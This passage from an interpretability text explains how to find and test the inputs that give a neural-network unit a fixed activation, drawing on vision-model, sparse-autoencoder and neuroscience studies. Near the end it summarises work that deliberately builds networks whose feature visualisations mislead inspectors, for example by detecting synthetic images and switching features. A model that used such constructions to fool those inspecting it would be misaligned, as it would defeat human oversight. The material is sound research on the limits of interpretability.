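In this formula, f(x) is the vector that input x produces at the same place, D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. The decoder is a small language model that receives z and learns to reproduce the input that produced it. Exact reproduction would give only one input, so they add noise to z and sample less likely tokens. They then run the original model on each result to check whether its vector is within ε of z.

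In one case study, researchers trained a small transformer to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times "v" appears before the bar. It was right 99.53% of the time. They then examined an input in which the letter to count was "g", which appeared three times. They treated another input's activation as the same if its distance from this input's activation vector was at most 10% of that vector's length.

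Partway through the first layer, at the "g" after the bar, the queried letter was also "g" in all the matching inputs, but some contained four g's instead of three. After the layer's final block of units, only inputs with exactly three matched. In the second layer, at the colon, the matching inputs still had a count of three, but the queried letter varied. The model had represented the count more precisely and then discarded most of the information about the letter, which was no longer needed.

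They confirmed this by replacing activations on the proposed path with those from an input that differed by one letter. Replacing them at either of two points on the path accounted for the full effect on the output.

Running the original model confirms that each input matches, but the decoder may still have missed some kinds of match. Huang and colleagues checked for missed kinds in one case study by listing inputs exhaustively. They also adjusted ε until the samples showed a coherent concept, which could make the information in a vector look more coherent than it is.

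The method is mainly for vectors, and for a single unit, the position to compare should be fixed in advance. By default, Huang and colleagues compare z with the vector at every position in a new text and use the closest. An accidental match is unlikely when hundreds of numbers have to match. But if a single unit's activation has a 5% chance of falling within the tolerance at each position, and the positions are independent, a text of 20 tokens has a 64% chance of at least one accidental match.

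We could give the decoder the unit's target activation instead of a vector. If we trained it on many texts, each labelled with the unit's activation on that text, it would learn roughly what kinds of text produce each activation, and we could discard any samples that miss the target. It would probably produce common kinds of match more often than rare ones, so it would work best alongside token swaps from several starting texts.

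## Inferring the feature from what the matching inputs share

When a search finds several inputs that give a unit the same activation, the features they share are candidates for what the unit detects, and the features that differ are candidates for what it ignores, but either inference can be wrong. Montúfar and colleagues made both inferences when they concluded from three altered faces that a unit responds to open eyes and mouths but not to eyebrows.

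An input that varies between a unit's preimages can still affect its activation. For the three-input unit, all three inputs vary between the preimages (2, 0, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 8), but the weighted sum 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is always 4.

We can find this sum without knowing the weights. Subtracting (2, 0, 0) from the other two preimages gives (1, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 8). Only multiples of the unit's weight vector, (2, −1, 0.5), are perpendicular to both differences. The preimages therefore share the value of a weighted combination of the inputs, but not the value of any single input.

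This calculation does not work for images. Twenty images have at most 19 independent differences, which leaves at least 150,509 independent directions along which all twenty agree. Even if the unit were a simple weighted sum, only one direction would correspond to its weights. The rest of the agreement would come from the starting points, the image generator or chance. A shared feature is therefore weak evidence of what the unit responds to until someone tests it. A difference between matching images shows that the whole change has no net effect on the activation, but parts of the change may have effects that cancel out.

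### Three units that agree on two inputs

Let x₁ and x₂ stand for how strongly an input shows two features, such as stripes and redness. Consider three possible units:

- The sum unit has the activation x₁ + x₂.
- The squares unit has the activation x₁² + x₂².
- The two-peak unit has the activation exp(−4‖x − (1, 0)‖²) + exp(−4‖x − (0, 1)‖²), where ‖x − (1, 0)‖ is the distance from the input to (1, 0). Its activation is high near either peak and falls quickly further away.

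| Input | Sum unit | Squares unit | Two-peak unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |

(0.71 is 1/√2, rounded.)

We couldn't tell the three units apart from (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone, but we can with the inputs between them. The sum unit's preimages of 1 lie on a straight line, so half of each feature activates it as much as all of one. The squares unit's preimages of 1 lie on a circle. Its activation stays the same as long as x₁² + x₂² does, whatever the balance between the features, like that of an ideal complex cell whose two filters output x₁ and x₂.

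The two-peak unit detects two separate things. Every path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where the activation is never above 0.27, so no path between the two inputs keeps the activation near 1. We usually can't prove this for a unit in a real network, because an image has too many dimensions to rule out every path.

Presenting each feature alone can also fail to distinguish two units. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² equals x₁² + x₂² whenever either feature is absent. Gollisch and Herz compare two model neurons that respond identically to either component alone, but one has straight lines of equal response and the other has circles.

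Gollisch and Herz also describe experiments on salamander retina cells that depended on such intermediate inputs. The experimenters divided the area each cell responds to into two halves and adjusted the brightness of both until the cell produced a set number of spikes. When both halves got darker, most cells had roughly circular curves, like the squares unit. But some cells needed unusually little contrast when both halves darkened equally, which put a notch in the curve that darkening one half at a time would not have revealed. The researchers called these cells homogeneity detectors because they seem suited to detecting large, uniform objects.

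The same cell can behave like different units for different inputs. Experimenters played pairs of clicks to locusts and adjusted the loudness of each click to keep the chance of a spike at 70%. The matching pairs lay near a straight line when the gap between clicks was very short, and near a circle when it was longer. Gollisch and Herz explain that the eardrum adds up closely spaced clicks before the receptor cell squares the signal, whereas with longer gaps the squaring comes first. So what we infer from one set of matching inputs may not hold for another set, even for the same unit.

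### From candidates to tests

These examples suggest a procedure for testing what a set of preimages appears to show:

1. Follow paths between the preimages and record the activation along them.
2. Change one property at a time, starting from several preimages.
3. Cover or replace parts of the input to find the region that matters.
4. Repeat the search at several target values.
5. Record how other units respond to the same inputs.

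To connect two preimages, we can first try a straight line, then a path that corrects the activation after each step. If the activation stays constant along the straight line, an increase in one feature may be offsetting a decrease in another, as in the sum unit, or the unit may be insensitive to the difference between the inputs. If the activation drops along the straight line but stays constant along a corrected path, the unit has a curved family of preimages, like the squares unit. If neither path keeps the activation constant, the preimages may show separate features, or the path-finding method may have got stuck, as described in the discussion of connectedness.

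The halfway point between two inputs also has to be meaningful. Averaging the pixels of a cat image and a car image superimposes faint versions of both, which isn't a useful midpoint. Mixing the two images' codes in an image generator may give a better path, but the images along that path then depend on the generator.

Single edits are easier to interpret, but the result depends on the starting input. Raising x₂ by 0.1 from (1, 0) changes the sum unit's activation to 1.1, the squares unit's to 1.01 and the two-peak unit's to 0.96. From this test alone, the squares unit seems to barely depend on x₂, but the same edit from (0, 1) raises its activation to 1.21. So we should repeat an edit from several different preimages before concluding that the unit doesn't respond to the property.

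In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used edits of this kind to test units that seemed to detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. They drew artificial curves and varied their direction, curvature and background. Each unit responded only to curves near its expected direction, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. The researchers had not found these units by searching for matching activations, but the test works equally well for a feature suggested by preimages. It is more convincing than a collection of similar-looking images because the researchers chose what to change and could have found that the unit responded to something else.

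### A varying region that still matters

The third test matters because a region that varies between preimages may still be essential to the unit's activation. Ding and colleagues showed this for mouse neurons with bipartite invariance. The varied images that activate these neurons combine a fixed pattern with a texture that can shift.

To find the two parts, they measured how much each pixel varied across a neuron's 20 images. The pixels that varied most became the variable part, and the rest became the fixed part. They tried several sizes for the variable part and chose the one that best combined strong predicted responses with differences between the images. They then tested the parts on living mice.

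Blanking out the fixed part of a neuron's best image lowered its response to 74%, while blanking out the variable part lowered it to 33%. The response depended more on the region that varied most between the images, so variation in a region doesn't show that the neuron ignores it. This neuron responds to the texture in that region, even when the texture shifts.

Blanking out a region also removes contrast, which could lower the response whatever the region contained, so Ding and colleagues also tried replacing the contents. Putting patches of natural images in the fixed part lowered the response to 55% of the response to the unaltered two-part images. Putting another neuron's texture in the variable part lowered it to 74%. The contents of both parts therefore matter, although the smaller drop suggests that another neuron's texture is often an acceptable substitute.

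Two models that divided up the images differently, one in which both parts could shift and one in which the parts overlapped completely, produced images that were less like the original 20 and drove the neurons less effectively. Together with the earlier result that a texture shifting everywhere produced only 31% of the response, this is good evidence that the fixed part is more than an accident of the search.

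The varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, but that average could have come from a mixture of full responses and complete failures. To check this, Ding and colleagues showed ten of the images 20 times each for 149 neurons. Only 18.4% of the images gave a response significantly below the 85% that the model required. This test is lenient because noise can hide a shortfall, and they estimate that a typical image produced 64% to 73% of the best response. Most images therefore worked, though somewhat less well than the model predicted. The search only required each predicted response to be above a threshold, so the images do not all give the same activation.

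Ding and colleagues also suggest that these neurons help detect the boundaries of objects. In 77% of the neurons they analysed, the variable part had finer detail than the fixed part. They used their fitted network to screen over a million crops from bird photographs in which people had marked each bird's outline. In the crops with the highest predicted responses, the outline matched the division between a neuron's fixed and variable parts better than in random crops.

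They also filled the birds and backgrounds with stripes of different widths and directions. For 99.1% of the neurons, the crop with the highest predicted response contained a boundary, compared with about 17% of simulated simple cells and 25% of simulated complex cells. The 99.1% figure comes from the fitted network's predictions, since the mice never saw the crops. Units that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 offer some indirect support. These units respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and they seem to help the network find object boundaries. The claim about boundaries is still less certain than the claim about the two parts, which the researchers tested directly.

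### Changing the target and looking at other units

*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* suggests repeating the search for different target values, because the shapes of the level sets help compare models of how a neuron combines its inputs. In the locust experiment with two tones, the matching pairs for each firing rate lay on an ellipse, and the ellipses for different rates were scaled copies of one another. The cell therefore weighted the two tones in the same proportions at each rate, which makes the inference from any one rate much safer.

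The two-peak unit's preimages form two separate loops at a target of 0.5, one around each peak, but a single loop around both peaks at a target of 0.2. The mixed input (0.71, 0.71) also matches the 0.2 target within a tolerance of 0.01. A researcher who searched only at 0.2 could find a continuous path between the two features and mistake them for one. The apparent feature can also change with the activation level, as it did for the face unit in CaffeNet, which seemed to prefer human faces at one level and dog faces at another.

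Olah and colleagues found that photographs that moderately activated curve-detecting units generally showed imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. We'd expect this if each unit detects one feature and its activation measures how well the input fits. If moderate activations came from unrelated objects, a description based on the images that activate the unit most strongly would be incomplete.

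Information missing from one unit's activation can be present in other units. When Olah and colleagues gradually rotated a photograph that activated a curve detector, that detector's activation faded and the detector for the next angle became active. Together, these detectors cover every angle. The layer therefore represents the curve's angle, even though each unit responds to only a small range of angles.

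Ding and colleagues ran a similar check in mice. Mice have poor eyesight, so a neuron's varied images might have looked alike to them, and we would then have learned little about that neuron from its apparent invariance. For each of 149 neurons, the researchers took two of its varied images and trained a simple classifier to tell from the whole population's activity which one the mouse had just seen. The median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is unlikely that the images looked alike to the mice.

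This comparison also helps show whether the invariance arises in the unit itself or earlier in the network. If every unit in the layer has the same activation for both images, an earlier layer may have discarded the difference between them. If other units have different activations for the two images, the difference reached the layer, and the unit's equal activations are more likely due to its own weights and nonlinearity.

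### Two generators driven by one neuron

Wang and Ponce faced this inference problem in their 2026 experiments on monkeys. They used recorded activity to guide two searches, one through texture-like images and the other through realistic pictures of objects. They alternated images from the two searches so that drift in the recording would affect both equally. For each image, they measured the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared.

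In the example with the brown curved surface and the bird-like creature, the final firing rates did not differ significantly (P = 0.33). They may still have differed, since the test used only about 130 images and neurons are noisy, but any difference was small compared with the noise. At another site, the object search produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and the texture search produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

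Such pairs have two possible explanations. The neuron might respond to two unrelated images, as the two-peak unit does, or to a local feature that both contain. To decide between them, Wang and Ponce built a map for each search of where the image seemed to matter:

1. They passed all the images from the search through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and took the activations from its last convolutional layer, which form a 13 by 13 grid.
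2. At each position in the grid, they fitted a linear model that predicted the firing rate from the activations at that position.
3. They recorded how well each model fitted. Positions with a good fit formed the map, which they call a mask.

If the neuron responds to a shared local feature in the same place, its masks from the two searches should be similar. The median correlation between masks was 0.13 across 84 pairs from the same site and 0.004 for pairs from different sites. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 6 × 10⁻⁷), but a correlation of 0.13 means that one mask accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlations also overlap heavily, ranging from −0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites.

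The masks have two further weaknesses as evidence for a shared feature. They show only location, so a neuron that responded to two unrelated patterns in the same part of the image would also produce similar masks. They also rely on correlation. During a successful search, the whole image changes as the firing rate rises, so the background can help predict the firing rate even if it has no effect on the neuron. Covering the highlighted region and recording the neuron again would be a more direct test.

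Wang and Ponce also compared contents by passing the final images through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and measuring how similar the resulting activations were. The average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites. The standard deviations across pairs were about 0.08, so the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Assuming roughly normal distributions, a random same-site pair would be more similar than a random different-site pair only about 56% of the time.

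Their other comparisons gave similarly small effects. The weights of the fitted models inside the most predictive region had a median correlation of 0.034 for the same site and 0.003 for different sites. The effect size they report implies that a same-site correlation would be higher than a different-site one about 60% of the time. Images they re-optimised on a fitted model to bring out the important features were somewhat more alike for the same site than for different sites. The largest gap, measured with AlexNet, was about a third of a standard deviation.

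The real effect could be larger than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. The similarity scores cover all 154 sessions, but both searches significantly raised the firing rate in only 87 of them, and an image from a failed search may not contain the neuron's preferred feature. The scores also cover most of the image, so differences in what the generators put around a small shared patch can lower them. Searches guided by units in artificial networks, which have no noise, gave the same ordering. Images made for one unit with different generators were more alike than images made for different units, but less alike than images made for one unit with the same generator.

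Wang and Ponce conclude that shared local features explain their results better than unrelated ones. I think the data support this only as a statement about averages. The same small differences could arise if a minority of sites had a clear shared feature and the others had none. Most recordings also combined the spikes of several neurons, so a site that responded to two unrelated images might contain a different neuron responding to each. The pair with the orange-red patch is suggestive, but someone would have to edit the patch to show that it drives the response.

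Their recordings also show that two images matched on average firing rate can produce responses with different timing. In the inferotemporal cortex, the texture images produced stronger responses from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and the object images did so from about 110 milliseconds onwards. Across the 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the images tended to be less alike when the time courses of their responses differed more (a correlation of −0.29). The difference in average firing rate did not significantly predict similarity. A unit in an ordinary image classifier outputs one number per image, so its responses can't differ in timing.

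### When one feature makes up for another

Both of the sum unit's features vary between its preimages, but its activation still depends on both. The activation stays the same because a change in one feature offsets the change in the other. According to Wang and Ponce, this kind of compensation is why most level sets have no simple description.

*Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* reports an experiment on neurons in the primary visual cortex. For each neuron, the researchers found two neighbouring regions that responded differently to coloured light. They then adjusted the light in both regions until the neuron reached a target firing rate, such as 30 spikes per second, and repeated this for many combinations. For some neurons, the combinations that produced the target rate lay close to a straight line. If a light in one region excited the neuron, an opposite light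 in the neighbouring region could cancel the effect, always in the same proportion.

If one light excites a neuron and another opposes that effect, a weak exciting light on its own could produce the same firing rate as a strong exciting light next to a strong opposing one. Someone who saw only these two stimuli might conclude that the opposing light has no effect on the neuron, but changing that light alone would change the firing rate.

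Not every neuron worked this way. The researchers scored 98 neurons by whether a line or a curve better predicted the matching combinations. A score of zero means both did equally well, and higher scores favour the curve. The median was −0.01 for 26 simple cells and 0.10 for 25 double-opponent cells, which compare colours across space. These two groups did not differ significantly. The median for the other 47 neurons was 0.28, so compensation in fixed proportions describes them less well.

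In a large set of preimages, properties that compensate for each other should vary together. For the sum unit with a target of 1, x₂ is always 1 − x₁, so the two have a correlation of −1. For the squares unit, if the preimages are spread evenly around the whole circle, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of zero even though x₁² and x₂² always add up to 1, so a check for only linear relationships would miss the compensation. It is therefore safer to treat a correlation as a hint and then edit the properties, first separately and then together. If each edit alone changes the activation but the combined edit doesn't, the properties compensate for each other.

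A search that rewards differences between inputs may find many changes that cancel each other's effects on the unit. Limits on pixel values prevent changes as extreme as those the three-input unit allows, but a diversity term still favours large changes that cancel over small changes that individually have no effect on the unit.

### Polysemantic units

Sometimes the preimages share no feature. The best-known example is unit 55 in a middle layer of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* found images of cats, foxes and cars for this unit. Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and call such units polysemantic.

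"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" rejects the idea that the unit detects something subtle that cats and cars share, because the optimised images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This is a reasonable argument, since adding whiskers would not increase the activation of a unit that responded only to a shape common to cats and cars. But it depends on how the images look, and a diversity term in the optimisation can add unrelated details. A useful test would be to remove the whiskers and fur from a cat image while keeping its overall shape. If the activation hardly changed, a shared shape would be a better explanation.

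Images that look unrelated can turn out to share a feature, as the dogs and the spoon did for the fur-detecting unit, so failing to think of a shared feature is weak evidence that none exists. The evidence that a unit is polysemantic is much stronger if its activation depends on different details in each kind of image and falls along every path tried between them.

Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic units to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over several units, presumably to represent more features than it has units. Suppose that one unit's activation is the strength of "cat" plus the strength of "car", and another's is "car" plus "dog". A cat then gives the pair of activations (1, 0), a dog gives (0, 1) and a car gives (1, 1). A cat and a car give the first unit the same activation but give the second unit different ones. The two units can therefore represent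 three features, although a cat and a dog together give the same pair as a car. This ambiguity matters little if cats and dogs rarely appear in the same image.

If a unit gives cats and cars the same activation but neighbouring units respond to them differently, later layers can still distinguish them. We can then infer little from the equal activations about whether the network represents cats and cars similarly, which is another reason to record other units' responses to the same preimages.

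The cat-and-car unit in this example is also a sum unit, since a moderate amount of each feature can give the same activation as a full amount of one. A unit can therefore show both compensation, which concerns how it combines features, and polysemanticity, which concerns how unrelated those features are. Units in InceptionV1 apply a ReLU to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so a polysemantic unit there may well resemble the sum unit more than the two-peak unit. An image with a cat and a car side by side would help to tell which it resembles, because the sum unit's activation rises to 2 when both features are fully present, while the two-peak unit's falls to 0.04.

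When a unit responds to several different features, it is better to group the preimages by their activations in the unit's layer and run the tests within each group than to look for one description that covers every preimage. This gives a list of features, each with its own invariances. For example, the unit's activation might stay the same when the fur colour of a cat face changes, or when the background behind a car front changes.

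Polysemantic units also make it harder to follow a computation from one layer to the next. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that we can't consider separately. *Feature Visualization* concludes that single units may not be the right thing to study, and also looks at combinations of units. Random combinations often seemed to have a clear meaning, but less often than single units did. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders are looking for better combinations, and the same tests apply to the latents they find.

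## Checking that the result belongs to the unit and not to the search

The inferences so far assume that the search for matching inputs worked as intended, but a faulty search can also produce a convincing set of images.

### Matches that disappear when the image is saved

A search adjusts pixel values as decimals, but an ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, this rounding moves a value by up to 0.002. Suppose a unit multiplies each of an image's 150,528 numbers by 0.25 or −0.25 and adds up the results. Most of the rounding errors cancel, but the activation still typically shifts by about 0.11, which can push a match outside a tolerance of 0.1.

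Resizing can do more damage. The unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + x₄ − x₃) has an activation of 2 for the row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1). If we shrink the row to half its width by averaging neighbours and then enlarge it again, every pixel becomes 0.5 and the activation drops to 0. Synthetic images often contain fine patterns of this kind.

Text has a similar problem. A search might place the tokens "exam" and "ple" side by side, but the tokenizer may encode the resulting text, "example", as a single token, which can give a different activation.

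The remedy is to save the final input, reload it, apply the network's usual preprocessing, and only then record the activation. If the activation misses the target, the search can continue from the rounded image.

It also helps to know what fraction of ordinary inputs give an activation within the same tolerance. If 30% of photographs do, twenty synthetic matches are easy to find and tell us little about what an input must contain to produce that activation.

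### Differences that don't count

A batch of twenty images may contain only two distinct ones. The average distance between pairs can fail to show this, as it did for the two clumps on the ring, but the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the batch will be close to zero. The distances between natural images with similar activations give a scale for comparison.

If the search returns copies of the same image, new starting points or a larger diversity weight may produce different ones. If they don't, the unit may reach that activation for only a narrow range of images, as a simple cell does near its maximum. A researcher who finds only two distinct images among twenty results should report two.

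The images can also differ only outside the unit's receptive field. If that field covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the other 95% of the pixels have no effect on the unit. When the diversity term compares whole images, the search can increase it mostly by changing those pixels. Any unit with the same receptive field would then appear to tolerate very different backgrounds.

To check how much of the difference between the inputs lies outside the unit's receptive field, we can paint that area grey in each input. The activation should stay the same, and we can then measure the distances between the inputs again using only what remains. In a vision transformer, a unit can usually depend on the whole image, so we have to cover one patch at a time and measure the effect on the activation.

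### Content from the starting image or the generator

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* gives examples of both consistent and uninformative results. Besides the single channels described earlier, it visualised latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Stable Diffusion, each at up to three denoising steps and with several random seeds.

One latent produced coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right, at every step tested and across seeds. The real images that activated it had the same diagonal composition but no object or texture in common, so the diagonal was hard to spot from those images alone. Another latent produced human figures at two of its three steps. At the third, it produced plain images that resembled the starting image, with an activation of 1.8, compared with 6.7 at its best step.

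The search started from steered images, made by amplifying the latent while Stable Diffusion generated a picture. When it started from random noise instead, it produced only noise for every latent in that test. The steered images could contain what the latent causes the model to draw, which isn't necessarily what activates the latent. Steering probably doesn't explain the diagonal strokes, though, because the steered images for that latent showed no consistent diagonal.

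In the same project, weak steering of one channel seemed to produce a house, but the house also appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed. An easy check is to run the same seeds on several other units. If content appears for all of them with one seed, it comes from the starting point. Content more likely belongs to a unit if it appears for that unit across many seeds and not for other units.

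Comparing units also helps to expose content that an image generator adds whatever the seed, as does the switch of generator suggested earlier.

Search settings can also change the apparent feature. For one latent in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the search first produced a muddy texture like a crowd. With stronger random shifts, rotations and rescaling, it produced something like cables, which matched the real images that activated the latent. The second picture may well be better, but the researchers chose the settings by eye. They also ran each search with and without noise added to the input, and showed the better result for each feature. Readers need to know about such choices to judge how often the method works.

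These searches also maximised the activation. The diagonal latent reached 10.6, while its highest activation in normal use was 3 to 4. A search with a target of 3 would show whether the diagonal also appears at an activation the latent reaches in normal use.

### Patterns that need no training

Some invariances, such as a channel average's tolerance of shifts, come from a network's architecture. The standard control is to repeat the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights, as Cadena and colleagues did for VGG-19.

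The target activations should be comparable in the trained and random networks. An activation of 3 might be ordinary in the trained network and unreachable in the random one, so it is better to set each target at the same percentile of that unit's activations on natural images. If the same change to the input leaves the activation nearly the same in both networks, the trained unit is still insensitive to that change, but training isn't needed to explain why.

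A sparse autoencoder needs its own control because its weights are separate from those of the model it is attached to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some weights frozen at random values. In a test of how well five latents together could identify a property of the input, the partly frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. Clear-looking preimages for a latent might likewise reflect the underlying model more than anything the autoencoder learned. Because the test measured classification rather than preimages, its result is only a reason to run the control.

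### Stories fitted to a few images

People easily find a theme in a handful of pictures. A fairer test is whether a description, or the images themselves, helps someone predict the unit's activation on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

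Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran an early experiment of this kind on channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw example images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with natural examples, 82% with synthetic examples, and close to the 50% expected by chance without examples. Natural examples also helped more than synthetic ones for channels that earlier researchers had chosen as especially easy to interpret.

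Synthetic images might still have the advantage claimed earlier, that they separate causes from correlations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies of the photograph with the square in different places and had to choose which one activated the unit more.

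Accuracy was 67% with synthetic examples and 60% with no examples, a usefulness of 7 percentage points by the formula above. Natural examples, and mixtures of natural and synthetic ones, did about as well, so the synthetic images didn't show their supposed advantage.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first kind of experiment to nine image networks, with about 84 units from each. Accuracy was around 80% with natural examples, and higher than with synthetic ones in every network where the researchers compared the two. This was the easiest version of the task, because the new photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the researchers instead chose stronger photographs from around the 99th percentile and weaker ones that were correspondingly less extreme,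 accuracy fell sharply in the two networks they tested, and was close to chance with synthetic examples.

The example images all came from the extremes of the unit's range, and they were a poor guide to activations only a little less extreme. Preimages of a moderate activation might be a better guide to other moderate activations, but none of these experiments included them.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues later found a flaw in the task, which they reported in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They repeated it for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range. These photographs should have been almost useless, but participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could sometimes rule out the wrong answer because it resembled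 the weakly activating examples.

The raw scores therefore overstate how well people understood the units, and by different amounts for different networks. But the flaw probably doesn't explain all of the advantage of natural examples. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy was 73% with a natural image and 65% with a synthetic one.

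Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Participants worked from nine natural images, heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those images, and one synthetic image. The features were sparse-autoencoder latents from six vision transformers.

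The median clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance, so people did learn something about where the features are active. But their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since they were most confident about features from DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. Because everyone saw natural and synthetic images together, we can't tell from this study how much the synthetic one helped. The older results are still the best direct comparison among these experiments, and in them natural examples did better.

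Automated scores are cheaper than human experiments, but the choice of score matters because a latent may do well on one and poorly on another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave a language model captions of image patches and a latent's activation on each patch, and asked it to describe the common concept. A language model then used the description to predict activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the researchers checked it in a user study. Common measures of a latent's interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another.

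We can adapt the prediction test to preimages by setting some of them aside before looking at any. Someone writes a description based on the rest, and someone else uses it to predict activations on the held-out preimages and on natural images. The test should include inputs with activations slightly above and below the target, since a target of 3 is easy to tell from an activation of 0. As a control, another person can do the same task with preimages from a different unit.

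### Synthetic images that a network handles differently

Even a description that predicts activations perfectly on synthetic images may fail on natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this happens by design. Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. It starts with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. A third unit, E, is a classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. The rest of the circuit can be written as

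B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a large number. On natural images, the term kE turns B off, so A copies the feather unit. On synthetic images, C is off and A copies the donut unit. Here are some invented activations with k = 100:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
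| Synthetic image of a donut | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Optimising an image for unit A produces a donut, but A does not respond to donuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues could also make the visualisation show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated the whole last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The classifier's task is mostly easy, because an optimised image differs visibly from a photograph at every stage of the search.

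Choosing a fixed target doesn't avoid the problem this circuit creates. If the target is 8, the synthetic donut is a valid preimage, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that A responds to donuts in photographs.

Their second method needs no classifier. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive on natural images and become active only when an input produces activations more extreme than any in the natural data. Maximisation produces such activations, so the added units determine the resulting image. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

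A search for an activation in the natural range is more likely to avoid this trick, since it can stop before the added units turn on. It can still fail, because an unusual input could activate the added units and reach the same total.

### The route through an ordinary network

Few researchers need to worry that someone built their network to deceive them, so Geirhos and colleagues asked whether an unmodified InceptionV1 also processes synthetic images differently from natural ones. They used output units, because each has a known class, and compared the activations that different images produced in every layer.

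The similarity is scaled so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 of photographs of different classes. If an optimised image of a cat works like a photograph of a cat, its similarity to cat photographs should be near 1. Through the first two-thirds of the layers it was near 0, so the optimised image was no more like a cat photograph than a photograph of a flower or a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

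Some difference in early layers isn't a problem, since two pictures of a cat can differ in colour and texture. But the low similarity extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, which is good evidence that these optimised images produce a high output largely through different computations. High similarity wouldn't prove that the computations were the same, because two images can produce similar activations in a layer for different reasons.

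We can adapt the check to preimages of a hidden unit, which has no class label. The comparison would use natural images with activations in the same band as the preimages:

1. Measure how similar those natural images are to one another in each layer before the unit.
2. Measure how similar they are to randomly chosen natural images.
3. See where the similarity between the preimages and the natural images in the band falls between these two values.

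If the first two values are almost equal, we can't learn anything from the check. This could easily happen with a polysemantic unit, because natural images may themselves activate it by several routes. Grouping those images first would help. Geirhos and colleagues tested only images that maximise activation, so preimages at an ordinary activation may behave more like photographs.

### When a visualisation guarantees a prediction

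Geirhos and colleagues also asked what an ideal visualisation could guarantee. Suppose it gives us the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, along with their values. If we then predict the activation on any other input by guessing the midpoint between those values, we are never wrong by more than half the range.

They prove that for neural networks in general, no rule for reading the visualisation can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any rule, there is another network with the same two extremes for which the rule is off by at least that much. The visualisation can't even guarantee that we can tell whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

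Even fairly strong assumptions about the function don't help much. The guarantee also fails for convex functions and for weighted sums of two or more inputs. Of the types of function considered, only constant functions and weighted sums of a single input allow exact prediction. If we know that the activation changes slowly enough everywhere, we can at least tell which extreme an input is closer to.

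Two units can have the same visualisations but respond differently to other inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sums 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are the same. But the input (1, 0) gives 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

A few preimages of a fixed value can distinguish these two units, while the exact maximum and minimum can't. For the first unit, the preimages of 0.5 all have x₁ between 0.44 and 0.56, while x₂ can be anything. For the second, the roles are reversed.

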